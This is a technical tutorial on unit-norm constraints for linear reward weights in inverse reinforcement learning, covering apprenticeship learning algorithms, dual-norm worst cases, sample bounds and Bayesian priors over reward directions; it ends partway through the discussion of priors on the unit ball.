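# Unit-norm constraints on linear reward weights and posteriors over reward directions

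## Linear rewards and why their scale is undetermined

A reward function gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for better situations. In reinforcement learning, an engineer usually writes this function by hand, and an algorithm then searches for the behavior that collects the largest total. Writing the function is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and from pedestrians, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng considered themselves competent drivers but were not confident they could put a weight on each of these.

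Reward learning estimates a reward from demonstrations or from a person's choices between alternatives. Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features and impose a unit-norm constraint, which requires the weight vector to have length 1, or at most 1. They do this because behavior shows how the weights compare with one another but usually doesn't determine their overall scale.

### Policies, features and value

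The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s) for each state s, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following π produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … with return R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. The value of the policy, V(π), is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no policy has a higher value.

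A linear reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), where φ(s) is a vector of k features that the designer chooses beforehand and w is the vector of weights. In the driving task, one feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might equal 1 in the middle lane. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that linear rewards are no less expressive, because the features can be any nonlinear function of the state. The designer still has to pick features that capture what matters. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the world is a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block, so the weight vector is a list of the 64 block rewards.

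Linearity gives the value of a policy a simple form:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t)]
  = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t)]
  = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t)]
  = w·μ(π)

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the sum and the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every step and on every run. The remaining term, μ(π), is the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. With γ = 0.9, a policy that keeps the car in the middle lane forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 of the middle-lane feature. If that feature has weight 0.3, it adds 3 to the policy's value. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every linear reward, even if they behave differently.

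### Multiplying the weights by a constant

Replacing w by cw, for any positive number c, changes the value of each policy π from w·μ(π) to (cw)·μ(π) = c(w·μ(π)). Multiplying every value by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies, so the optimal policies stay the same. A negative c would reverse the ranking. If c = 0, every policy has value 0, so every policy is optimal and the all-zero reward fits any behavior.

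Multiplying the reward by c does change differences in value. Policy loss, which is the value of the best policy under a reward minus the value of the evaluated policy under the same reward, is also multiplied by c. A loss of 2 becomes 0.02 when c = 0.01 and 2,000 when c = 1,000, though the underlying preferences stay the same. Brown and Niekum call the task of bounding the loss ill-posed for this reason, since a suitable c can put it anywhere from zero upward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, draw the same consequence for tolerances: for any fixed ε > 0, every policy is within ε of optimal once the reward has been shrunk enough. They argue that a tolerance of ε has a definite meaning when the environment actually gives a numerical reward, but not when the reward is only a mathematical device for representing preferences. They add that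 in learning from demonstrations, the scale of the true reward is unknown.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behavior. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified degeneracy as the central difficulty, meaning that a large set of rewards, always including the all-zero reward, makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to pick a reward from this set that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

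The Bayesian version keeps the whole set and places a probability distribution over it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with a small example. The demonstrated action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain why the demonstrator keeps returning there, and the demonstrations don't show which explanation is correct.

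Their method begins with a prior distribution over rewards and a model of how the demonstrator acts. For a state s and an action a, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on, under the weights w. The demonstrator then picks a with the softmax probability

P(a | s, w) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β is the inverse temperature, which expresses how reliably the demonstrator follows the reward. (Ramachandran and Amir write it as α, Brown and Niekum as c.) Suppose there are two actions and their Q-values differ by 1. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, at β = 1 the better action has probability 0.73, and at β = 5 it has probability 0.99. Multiplying these probabilities over all demonstrated state-action pairs gives the likelihood of w. The likelihood times the prior, rescaled so that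 the total is 1, is the posterior.

Preferences call for a similar model. A person sees two trajectories and says which is better. Write Φ₁ and Φ₂ for the discounted feature totals along the two. Under the Bradley-Terry model the person prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂))).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a constant added to every score cancels. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes this ambiguity by making the scores sum to zero, but that constraint does not fix their scale.

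In both formulas w and β appear only as a product, because the optimal Q-values grow in proportion to w. Doubling the weights and halving β therefore changes no probability. An analyst who assumes a value for β can learn about scale from the data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in detail in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With unlimited comparisons and a known β, the frequency of a person's mistakes measures the difference in reward between two trajectories, because mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. Noiseless comparisons are less informative than comparisons with the right form of noise, since they reveal only the order of the trajectories, which stays the same when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.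 It also depends on β, which in practice the analyst has to guess or estimate along with the other unknowns.

### Norms, spheres and balls

A norm measures the size of a vector, and three of them matter here. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For w = (3, −4), they are 7, 5 and 4. A norm's unit sphere is the set of vectors whose norm is exactly 1, and its unit ball also includes vectors with smaller norms. Dividing a nonzero vector by its norm puts it on the unit sphere, so (3, −4) becomes (0.6, −0.8) on the L2 sphere and roughly (0.43, −0.57) on the L1 sphere.

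With two features, the weights can be plotted with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis. The L2 sphere is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The L1 sphere is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which touches the circle at its corners and lies inside it everywhere else. The L1 and L2 balls are these shapes with their interiors included. A ray from the origin at 45 degrees crosses the diamond at (0.5, 0.5) and the circle at about (0.71, 0.71). Scaling a weight vector to unit norm therefore gives the same result under both norms if only one feature has nonzero weight, but different results if both do. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, which restricts them to the upper right edge of the diamond.

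A unit-sphere constraint fixes the scale of the weights and excludes the zero vector, whereas a unit-ball constraint only caps the scale and so allows zero and every shorter vector. Abbeel and Ng assume an L1 ball. Since their features lie between 0 and 1, the cap keeps every reward between −1 and 1, and their performance guarantee relies on this bound. Brown and Niekum require an L1 norm of exactly 1, although they describe their samples as staying on the "L1-norm unit ball". Authors often use the two words loosely, so it is safer to check whether the formula has = or ≤.

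Brown and Niekum observe that their constraint rules out only the all-zero reward, since any other reward can be rescaled to fit. This is normally harmless, but Lazzati and colleagues describe a case in which only the all-zero reward makes the expert optimal. There are two states, two actions and a single feature, and the expert always takes the first action. In the first state, the feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second; in the second state, these values are swapped. A positive weight makes the expert's action suboptimal in the second state and a negative weight makes it suboptimal in the first, so only w = 0 fits both. With one feature, the unit sphere contains only the points 1 and −1, and neither fits. Inference with a softmax likelihood would still produce a posterior. If the demonstrations visit both states equally often, the two points have equal likelihood, and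 half of the expert's actions are mistakes under each. The poor fit is a sign of badly chosen features, but it would not be visible from the normalized posterior alone.

### Different directions, same behavior

Once the scale is fixed, weight vectors can differ only in direction. Many directions can be compatible with the same behavior, and fixing the norm does not rule out any of them.

The block world shows how far this can go. Let w reward the first block only: w = (1, 0, …, 0). Now add 1 to all 64 weights, which gives (2, 1, …, 1). Every cell lies in exactly one block, so every state's reward rises by 1 and every policy's value rises by 1/(1 − γ). The ranking of policies is unchanged, and so is every policy loss. The L1 norm of the new vector is 65, however, and normalizing it yields (2/65, 1/65, …, 1/65). This is a different point on the L1 sphere with the same optimal policies, and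 each policy loss under it is one sixty-fifth of the loss under (1, 0, …, 0). An additional constraint, for instance that the weights sum to zero, would remove this freedom. The norm by itself does not. (Adding a constant is harmless here because the process never ends. Where a policy can cut an episode short, the constant changes what is optimal, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) accordingly limits the claim to tasks that control episode length.)

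Adding a constant is the simplest of a larger family of reward changes that leave the ranking of policies intact. For any function F of the state, γF(s′) − F(s) can be added to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which no policy can influence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even unlimited data from a softmax-type expert leaves F undetermined. A linear reward narrows the family, because the added term must itself be a weighted sum of the chosen features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the weight changes undetectable from behavior are exactly those that change the reward by a term of this form. For some feature sets, no such weight changes exist. In any case, finite demonstrations leave more rewards possible than unlimited data would,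 as in Ramachandran and Amir's three-state example.

### Two policies and two weight vectors

A small example, used from here on, has two features and only two available policies. Policy A has feature expectations μ = (1, 0), and policy B has μ = (0, 1.2). A is at least as good as B whenever w₁ ≥ 1.2w₂. The line w₁ = 1.2w₂ passes through the origin and cuts both the circle and the diamond into equal halves. So an observer who knows that the demonstrator is optimal and sees the demonstrator choose A can rule out only half of the directions.

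Suppose the demonstrations were less clear-cut and the posterior put probability 0.6 on w = (1, 0) and 0.4 on w = (0, 1). A real posterior would normally spread over the whole sphere, but using two points keeps the arithmetic simple. Both vectors have norm 1 under L1, L2 and L∞, so the choice of norm makes no difference at this stage.

| Weight vector | Probability | Value of A | Value of B | Loss of A | Loss of B |
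|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

A's loss of 1.2 in the second row depends on the length of that row's weight vector. If the analyst had written the same direction as (0, 5), B would still be the better policy, but A's loss would be 6. With (0, 0.1), the loss would be 0.12. By giving both vectors length 1, the analyst has assumed that a unit of the first feature, if the first vector is right, matters as much as a unit of the second feature if the second vector is right.

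## Norm limits in algorithms that match an expert's feature expectations

In the example of policies A and B, the analyst chose the length of each weight vector, and that choice determined the size of every loss. The length of w also matters for algorithms that match an expert's feature expectations. A policy that matches them exactly has the expert's value, whatever the length of w. But an algorithm that learns from a finite number of demonstrations can match them only approximately, and a small mismatch guarantees a small loss in value only if the weights are not too large. These methods therefore limit the norm of w.

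### From close features to close performance

Abbeel and Ng start from a Markov decision process without its reward. The expert follows a policy π_E with feature expectations μ_E, and the expert need not be optimal. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the true reward is R*(s) = w*·φ(s) for some unknown w* with ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1. The aim is to find a policy π̃ whose feature expectations are within an L2 distance ε of the expert's. For any w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, it then follows that

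|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)|
  ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂
  ≤ 1·ε

The second line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is at most the product of their L2 lengths. The third line uses ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. (To see that the L2 norm never exceeds the L1 norm, square both. The squared L1 norm contains every squared entry, plus cross terms that cannot be negative.)

The algorithm can measure the distance between feature expectations but not the difference in value, which depends on the unknown weights w*. Limiting the norm of w* lets the distance bound the difference in value, and a looser limit gives a proportionally weaker bound. If w* could have norm 10, a distance of ε could mean a difference in value as large as 10ε.

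### The max-margin and projection algorithms

Abbeel and Ng's first algorithm builds up a list of policies.

1. Choose any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations.
2. Among all w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, find the one that maximizes the smallest of the margins w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)) over the policies π_j found so far. Call this smallest margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

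Step 2 produces a guess at the reward, chosen so that the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin. Without a norm limit, this step would have no solution whenever a positive margin is possible, because doubling w would double the margin. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses the same optimization to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here one group contains only μ_E, and the other contains the feature expectations of the listed policies.

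At each iteration, the margin t is also the L2 distance from μ_E to the nearest feature expectations that a mixture of the listed policies can reach. An agent follows a mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of a run and keeping it throughout, so the mixture's feature expectations are the average of the policies' feature expectations, weighted by their probabilities. When the algorithm stops, some mixture is therefore within ε of μ_E, and a second optimization finds its probabilities. Alternatively, the designer can inspect the policies and pick one. For every w in the L2 ball, at least one listed policy has a value no more than ε below the expert's, but which one depends on w. Abbeel and Ng show that the designer never has to inspect more than k + 1 policies.

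Policies A and B again have feature expectations (1, 0) and (0, 1.2). If the expert tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between them, μ_E = (0.5, 0.6). If the algorithm starts with A, the difference μ_E − μ(A) is (−0.5, 0.6), which has L2 length 0.78, so step 2 returns w = (−0.64, 0.77) and t = 0.78. Under this w, A is worth −0.64 and B is worth 0.92, so step 4 adds B. The expert's feature expectations are halfway between those of the two listed policies, so no reward gives the expert a higher value than both, and t falls to 0. The nearest mixture is a fair coin toss between A and B, which matches the expert's feature expectations exactly.

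The second algorithm, the projection method, avoids the optimization in step 2. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of its current mixture. After each new policy π, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ(π):

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ(π) − μ̄), with α = (μ(π) − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖₂²

In the projection method, the next weight vector is w = μ_E − μ̄. Its L2 length is the remaining distance to the expert's feature expectations, so it shrinks as the algorithm proceeds and usually isn't 1. The planning step is unaffected because it needs only the direction of w. The search therefore doesn't use the norm limit, which matters only for the guarantee.

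Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most O(k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε))) iterations. In their grid world with 64 features, the projection method converged slightly faster than the other version. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which minimizes a convex function over a convex set. The known analysis of Frank-Wolfe removes the logarithmic factor from the bound. The paper also proposes a variant that reduces the weight of bad policies in the mixture. Its iteration count grows with log(1/ε), multiplied by a constant that depends on the geometry of the achievable feature expectations.

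### Why the theory uses one ball and the algorithm another

Abbeel and Ng assume that w* lies in the L1 ball, but their algorithm searches the L2 ball, as they point out in a footnote. The guarantee still holds because the L2 ball contains the L1 ball. When the algorithm stops, no weight vector in the L2 ball, and therefore none in the L1 ball, gives the expert an advantage of more than ε over the final mixture.

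The L1 limit on w* keeps rewards between −1 and 1, but an L2 limit of 1 would allow rewards as large as √k, where k is the number of features. For example, with 64 features, the vector (1/8, …, 1/8) has L2 norm 1 and gives a reward of 8 to a state in which every feature equals 1.

The L2 ball suits the search because it turns the problem into Euclidean geometry, with distances, projections and separating planes. However, it also includes weight vectors that the theory rules out, such as (0.71, 0.71), whose L1 norm is 1.41. Because the algorithm protects against these too, it may keep running after it has reached a policy good enough for every w in the L1 ball. The reverse substitution would be unsafe, because an algorithm that checked only the L1 ball, when w* could be anywhere in the L2 ball, could underestimate the worst loss by a factor of √k.

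Later papers often simplify this history. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) attributes the L2 unit ball to Abbeel and Ng, and so do Zahavy and colleagues, who add that the assumption loses no generality because scaling a reward doesn't change the resulting policy. That is true of the optimal policy, but scaling does change how strict a given tolerance ε is. Relative to the size of the rewards, an ε of 0.1 is stricter when they can reach 8 than when they cannot exceed 1.

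### The dual norm as a worst case

Suppose an apprentice follows π, and let x = μ_E − μ(π) be its shortfall in each feature. Under weights w, the apprentice's value falls short of the expert's by w·x. If w can be anything in a given unit ball, the worst shortfall is the maximum of w·x over that ball, which is the dual norm of x.

For the L2 ball, Cauchy-Schwarz gives w·x ≤ ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂. The vector w = x/‖x‖₂ has length 1 and reaches the bound, so the dual norm is also the L2 norm.

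For the L1 ball,

w·x ≤ Σ|w_i||x_i| ≤ (max_i |x_i|) Σ|w_i| ≤ ‖x‖∞.

The weights reach this bound when the feature with the largest absolute mismatch has weight 1 or −1, matching the sign of x_i, and all others have weight 0. The worst case over the L1 ball is therefore the largest absolute mismatch. Over the L∞ ball, each weight can separately be 1 or −1, so the worst case is the sum of all the absolute mismatches, and the dual norm is the L1 norm.

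If the expert follows A and the apprentice follows B, then x = (1, −1.2).

| Permitted weights | Worst w | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | (0, −1) | 1.2 |
| L2 ball | (0.64, −0.77) | 1.56 |
| L∞ ball | (1, −1) | 2.2 |

The policies are the same in all three rows, and only the set of permitted rewards changes. Conversely, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that minimizing any norm of the difference from the expert is equivalent to a game in which an opponent picks the reward from the unit ball of the dual norm. An engineer who measures feature mismatch by L2 distance is therefore also choosing which rewards to guard against, perhaps without noticing.

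### Syed and Schapire's game

An apprentice that matches a poor expert will also be poor. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, address this by restricting the weights further, requiring them to be nonnegative and sum to 1. The features can now lie between −1 and 1, and the designer must define them so that more of a feature is never worse. For instance, the feature for collisions is higher when there is no contact.

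The apprentice then looks for the mixed policy ψ that attains

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E],

where w ranges over the permitted weights. This is a zero-sum game between an apprentice, who chooses a policy, and an opponent, who chooses a reward to make that policy look as bad as possible relative to the expert. The weights form a probability distribution over features, so the game has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. As Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, note, the opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the one feature where the apprentice compares worst with the expert.

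The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent has to announce w first. The apprentice can then play an optimal policy for that w, which is at least as good as the expert's.

The number of columns grows exponentially with the number of states, so writing out the whole game is impractical. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which they call MWAL:

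1. Give each of the k features the weight 1/k.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), and its feature expectations μ.
3. For each feature i, compute g_i = ((1−γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the policy does better than the expert on that feature.
4. Multiply the weight of feature i by β^(g_i), where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) is a fixed number below 1. (This β controls the step size and is unrelated to the inverse temperature.) Then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
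5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the mixture that gives each of the T policies equal probability.

If the latest policy falls short of the expert on a feature, that feature loses less weight than the others. Its share of the total weight therefore grows after rescaling, so it counts more in the reward used to choose the next policy. In practice the algorithm replaces μ_E with an estimate from demonstrations.

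Knowing the signs of the weights can let an algorithm outperform the expert. Suppose a suboptimal expert follows a third policy, C, with feature expectations (0.2, 0.3). An algorithm that matches features would reproduce C's totals. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin toss gives (0.5, 0.6), which is 0.3 more of each feature. Since the weights sum to 1, this mixture is worth exactly 0.3 more than the expert's policy under every permitted reward, and v* = 0.3. If the signs were unknown, the opponent could choose w = (−1, 0), and the same mixture would be worth 0.3 less than the expert's policy.

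Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method copied this behavior, while MWAL produced a policy that drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events. They also ran MWAL with no expert, by setting μ_E to zero, and got the same results. The improvement over the bad expert evidently came from the signs the designers had built into the features. With a fast expert who was indifferent to collisions, MWAL kept the speed and reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

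Whether the new policy is an improvement depends on those signs being right. A driver who tries to hit cars presumably has a reward that gives collisions positive weight, and under that reward MWAL's policy is worse than the expert's. MWAL's guarantee doesn't apply because the true weights lie outside the permitted set. Abbeel and Ng deliberately demonstrated two driving styles that involved hitting other cars. Their algorithm makes no assumption about signs and, as expected, reproduced both.

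A designer who is unsure of the sign of a feature's weight can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature, and adding one feature that is always 0, recovers the full L1 ball of rewards but roughly doubles k. It also means the apprentice can no longer beat the expert. Syed (2010) proves in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that an optimal apprentice must match the expert exactly on any feature that appears with both signs. If the apprentice collected more of the feature than the expert, it would collect less of the feature's negative, and the opponent could put all the weight on that negative. v* would then be below 0, which is impossible.

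### How many demonstrations the guarantees require

Both pairs of researchers ask how many expert runs, m, are enough for the apprentice to come within ε of the required value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Abbeel and Ng: m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Syed and Schapire: m ≥ 18/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Syed and Schapire's theorem uses 2/(ε′(1−γ))² in place of 18/(ε(1−γ))², where ε′ is one third of what remains of ε after subtracting allowances for imperfect planning, inexact feature expectations, shortened demonstrations and a reward that isn't exactly linear. If all these errors are zero, ε′ = ε/3 and the two expressions are equal.

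The table gives both bounds for δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1. Rewards are at most 1, so a policy's value is at most 1/(1−γ), and this ε is a tenth of that maximum.

| Number of features k | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,750 runs | about 7,890 runs |
| 9 | about 10,600 runs | about 10,600 runs |
| 64 | about 100,000 runs | about 14,100 runs |

The bounds cross at k = 9, where 2k = 18, and at k = 64 Syed and Schapire's bound is about seven times smaller. Both bounds give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient in the worst case, and experiments usually need far fewer.

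Both proofs begin by applying Hoeffding's inequality to one feature, whose expected total, multiplied by 1 − γ, lies between 0 and 1. The average over m runs misses the true value by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). For k features, the probability that at least one misses by more than τ is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m). Setting this equal to δ produces the term ln(2k/δ) in both bounds.

The proofs differ in how they combine the errors of the separate features. Abbeel and Ng require the vector of errors to have L2 length at most ε/2. Errors of size τ in all k features give a length of √k·τ, so each feature must be accurate to within ε/(2√k). Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so making it √k times smaller takes k times as many runs.

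Syed and Schapire instead pair the L1 norm of the weights with the L∞ norm of the errors. For an error vector e, |w·e| ≤ ‖w‖₁‖e‖∞, by the same argument that gave the dual norm of the L1 ball. A weight vector with L1 norm 1 divides a fixed total among the features, so the error in value is at most the largest error in any one feature. With 64 features each off by 0.01, the L2 length of the error is 0.08, but the error in value is at most 0.01 for any weight vector in the L1 ball. The number of features then matters only through its logarithm.

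The constant is larger for two reasons. Features between −1 and 1 have twice the range of features between 0 and 1, so they require four times as many runs. Syed and Schapire also split ε into three parts rather than two, because sampling error enters their proof twice and the error from stopping after T rounds enters once. This multiplies the number of runs by another 9/4, which raises the constant from 2 to 2 × 4 × 9/4 = 18.

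Abbeel and Ng also assume ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1, so they could have used the same pairing. When a mixture of policies can achieve the estimate of μ_E, which is the case their published proof covers in full, their algorithm gets within ε/2 of the estimate in L2 distance, and therefore in every feature. If the estimate is also within ε/2 of the truth in every feature, the total error in each feature is at most ε, and 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) runs are enough. Syed and Schapire say, after a conversation with Abbeel, that they believe their sample analysis also applies to the projection method, and they don't count it as an advantage of MWAL. The argument is less straightforward when the estimate lies outside the achievable set, because the projection method then finds the nearest achievable point in L2 distance, and small errors in many features can add up to a larger error in one.

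If w* could be anywhere in the L2 ball, the L∞ pairing would no longer be enough. The weight vector (1/8, …, 1/8) would turn 64 feature errors of 0.01 into an error in value of 0.08. The factor k would then be needed to cover the larger set of weights. But these weights also allow rewards of up to 8 instead of 1. If the analyst scaled ε by the same factor, √k, to keep it a constant fraction of the largest possible reward, the factor k would cancel. How strongly the bound varies with the number of features therefore depends partly on the unit used for ε.

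Norms also affect the number of iterations. MWAL needs on the order of log k iterations, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, and Zahavy and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of norm. Syed later simplified the projection method and proved that k/(ε(1−γ))² iterations suffice when μ_E is known exactly. With 64 features and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, this bound is 6,400 iterations, and the corresponding bound for MWAL is about 1,870. The linear program of Syed and colleagues solves the game directly and was up to a hundred times faster than MWAL in their experiments.

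*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) still uses both the L1 limit on w* and the Cauchy-Schwarz argument. Its algorithm quadratically improves how the computation per iteration scales with the number of features, but it scales worse with ε and 1 − γ. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) compares two constraints on the cost function in an inventory problem. The estimates settled faster when the cost had to be a weighted average of three features (ordering costs, holding costs and sales) than when the cost of each state-action pair could vary freely within a box, which is an L∞ ball. The speedup can't be credited to the shape of the set alone, because the first constraint also leaves only three weights to estimate instead of one number for every state-action pair.

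### A guarantee about performance

None of these theorems guarantees that the algorithm finds w*. Suppose the true weights for the expert who tosses a fair coin between A and B are (6/11, 5/11), or about (0.55, 0.45). A and B are then equally good, so the expert is optimal. The max-margin algorithm planned with only one weight vector, (−0.64, 0.77), which is perpendicular to w* and gives the first feature a negative weight although its true weight is positive. The algorithm's final policy still matches the expert's performance exactly.

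Each w in these algorithms points from the apprentice's current feature expectations towards the expert's, and is used to find the next useful policy. The final mixture may combine policies that were optimal for quite different weight vectors, and there may be no single reward for which that mixture is the only optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantees depend only on matching feature expectations. The weights in their driving experiments did look sensible, though they noted that their theory doesn't guarantee this. For a demonstrator who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the middle lane had a weight of 0.81 and collisions had 0.01. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise teaches the method as a way to reach comparable performance even when the recovered reward differs from the true one.

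Guarantees about the weights require a model of how the expert chooses. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses linear rewards, limits the L2 norm of the weights, and considers policies that trade off reward against randomness. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. This error measure ignores weight changes that do not affect behavior, so the result may not identify a unique weight vector.

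The distinction matters when someone reuses the weights in a new environment. The matching guarantee covers only the environment in which the algorithm compared feature expectations. In a new environment, different policies are available, with different feature totals, and the vector (−0.64, 0.77) would favor a policy that avoids the first feature, even though the expert values that feature.

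## Priors on the unit sphere and the unit ball, and how they are sampled

Bayesian methods estimate the weights themselves, using the softmax and Bradley-Terry likelihoods. They impose the norm constraint through the prior, which gives zero probability to any weight vector off the sphere or outside the ball. Most papers make the prior uniform over the remaining vectors. A uniform prior still makes assumptions, which depend on the norm, the number of features, and whether the set is a sphere or a ball.

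### β as the noise level

Both likelihoods depend on w and β only through their product, so the likelihood of the data can be written L(βw). On the unit sphere the length of w is fixed, so β alone sets how noisy the choices are. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that none of the axiom systems that lead to softmax choice determines β, and that a claim about the right temperature has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

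Fixing the norm of the reward weights makes β interpretable, but the interpretation depends on which norm is fixed. A reward that weights all k features equally is √k times larger on the L2 sphere than on the L1 sphere, so at the same β the log-odds of every choice are also √k times larger. For k = 64, that is a factor of 8. A reward that depends on a single feature is the same size on both spheres, so no single conversion factor for β can make the two constraints agree for every direction.

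The size of the features matters too. In *The Missing Coefficients*, the reward difference between two responses never exceeds 1. With β = 1, the probability of preferring either response would stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so even a perfectly consistent annotator would look error-prone. The paper therefore infers the temperature from the data. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, also set β = 1 for Atari games, but there a return is an undiscounted sum over hundreds or thousands of steps. In Beam Rider, the average predicted returns of their two weakest test policies differ by 5.6. At β = 1, that gap implies a wrong preference about 0.4% of the time. In small grid worlds, where demonstrations last 20 steps, the same researchers used β = 50.

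Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much a wrong β harms reward inference. Their rewards assign a value to each of four tile colors in a grid world and have L2 norm 1, and they approximated the sphere with a grid of 1,000 points. They simulated a person acting on four known rewards, fitted β to the behavior, and then used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward. It gave much lower regret than the default of β = 1 when the person was noisier than the default implies, but only slightly lower regret when the person was more reliable.

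Overestimating β is usually riskier than underestimating it because people make mistakes. If a person picks an option that the true reward ranks lower by a gap g, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βg), so with a high β, a few mistakes can rule out the true reward. A low β makes the posterior too broad, which usually does little harm to the choice of policy. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate exists. But they also found that underestimating β increased the error in the weights themselves, and a performance bound computed from the posterior depends on its width as well as its center. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery, and did no harm with comparisons, which the participants found easy.

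### What the length of w does in a ball

In the unit ball, the length of w can vary, so w = ru, where u is a direction with norm 1 and r is a length between 0 and 1. The likelihood becomes L(βru), so the effective inverse temperature is βr. A shorter vector in the same direction describes the same preferences with noisier choices, and the zero vector makes both options equally likely.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) use such a prior in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their method aims to learn the reward from few questions by choosing which pairs of robot trajectories to show a person. They restrict w to the L2 unit ball on the grounds that w and cw yield the same preferences for any positive c. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) keep the prior and the reason in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, but now refer to "true preferences". That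 qualification is needed because both papers assume softmax noise, under which w and cw give different answer probabilities even though the error-free answers are the same. Their likelihood has no separate β, which amounts to β = 1, so the ball leaves the noise level unknown and only limits how reliable the person can be.

A uniform prior on the ball also contains a definite belief about r. Under a uniform distribution, probability is proportional to volume. Shrinking a k-dimensional ball by a factor x multiplies its volume by x^k, so

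P(r ≤ x) = x^k.

This holds for the ball of any norm, provided r is measured in that norm. Setting x^k = 1/2 gives a median length of 2^(−1/k).

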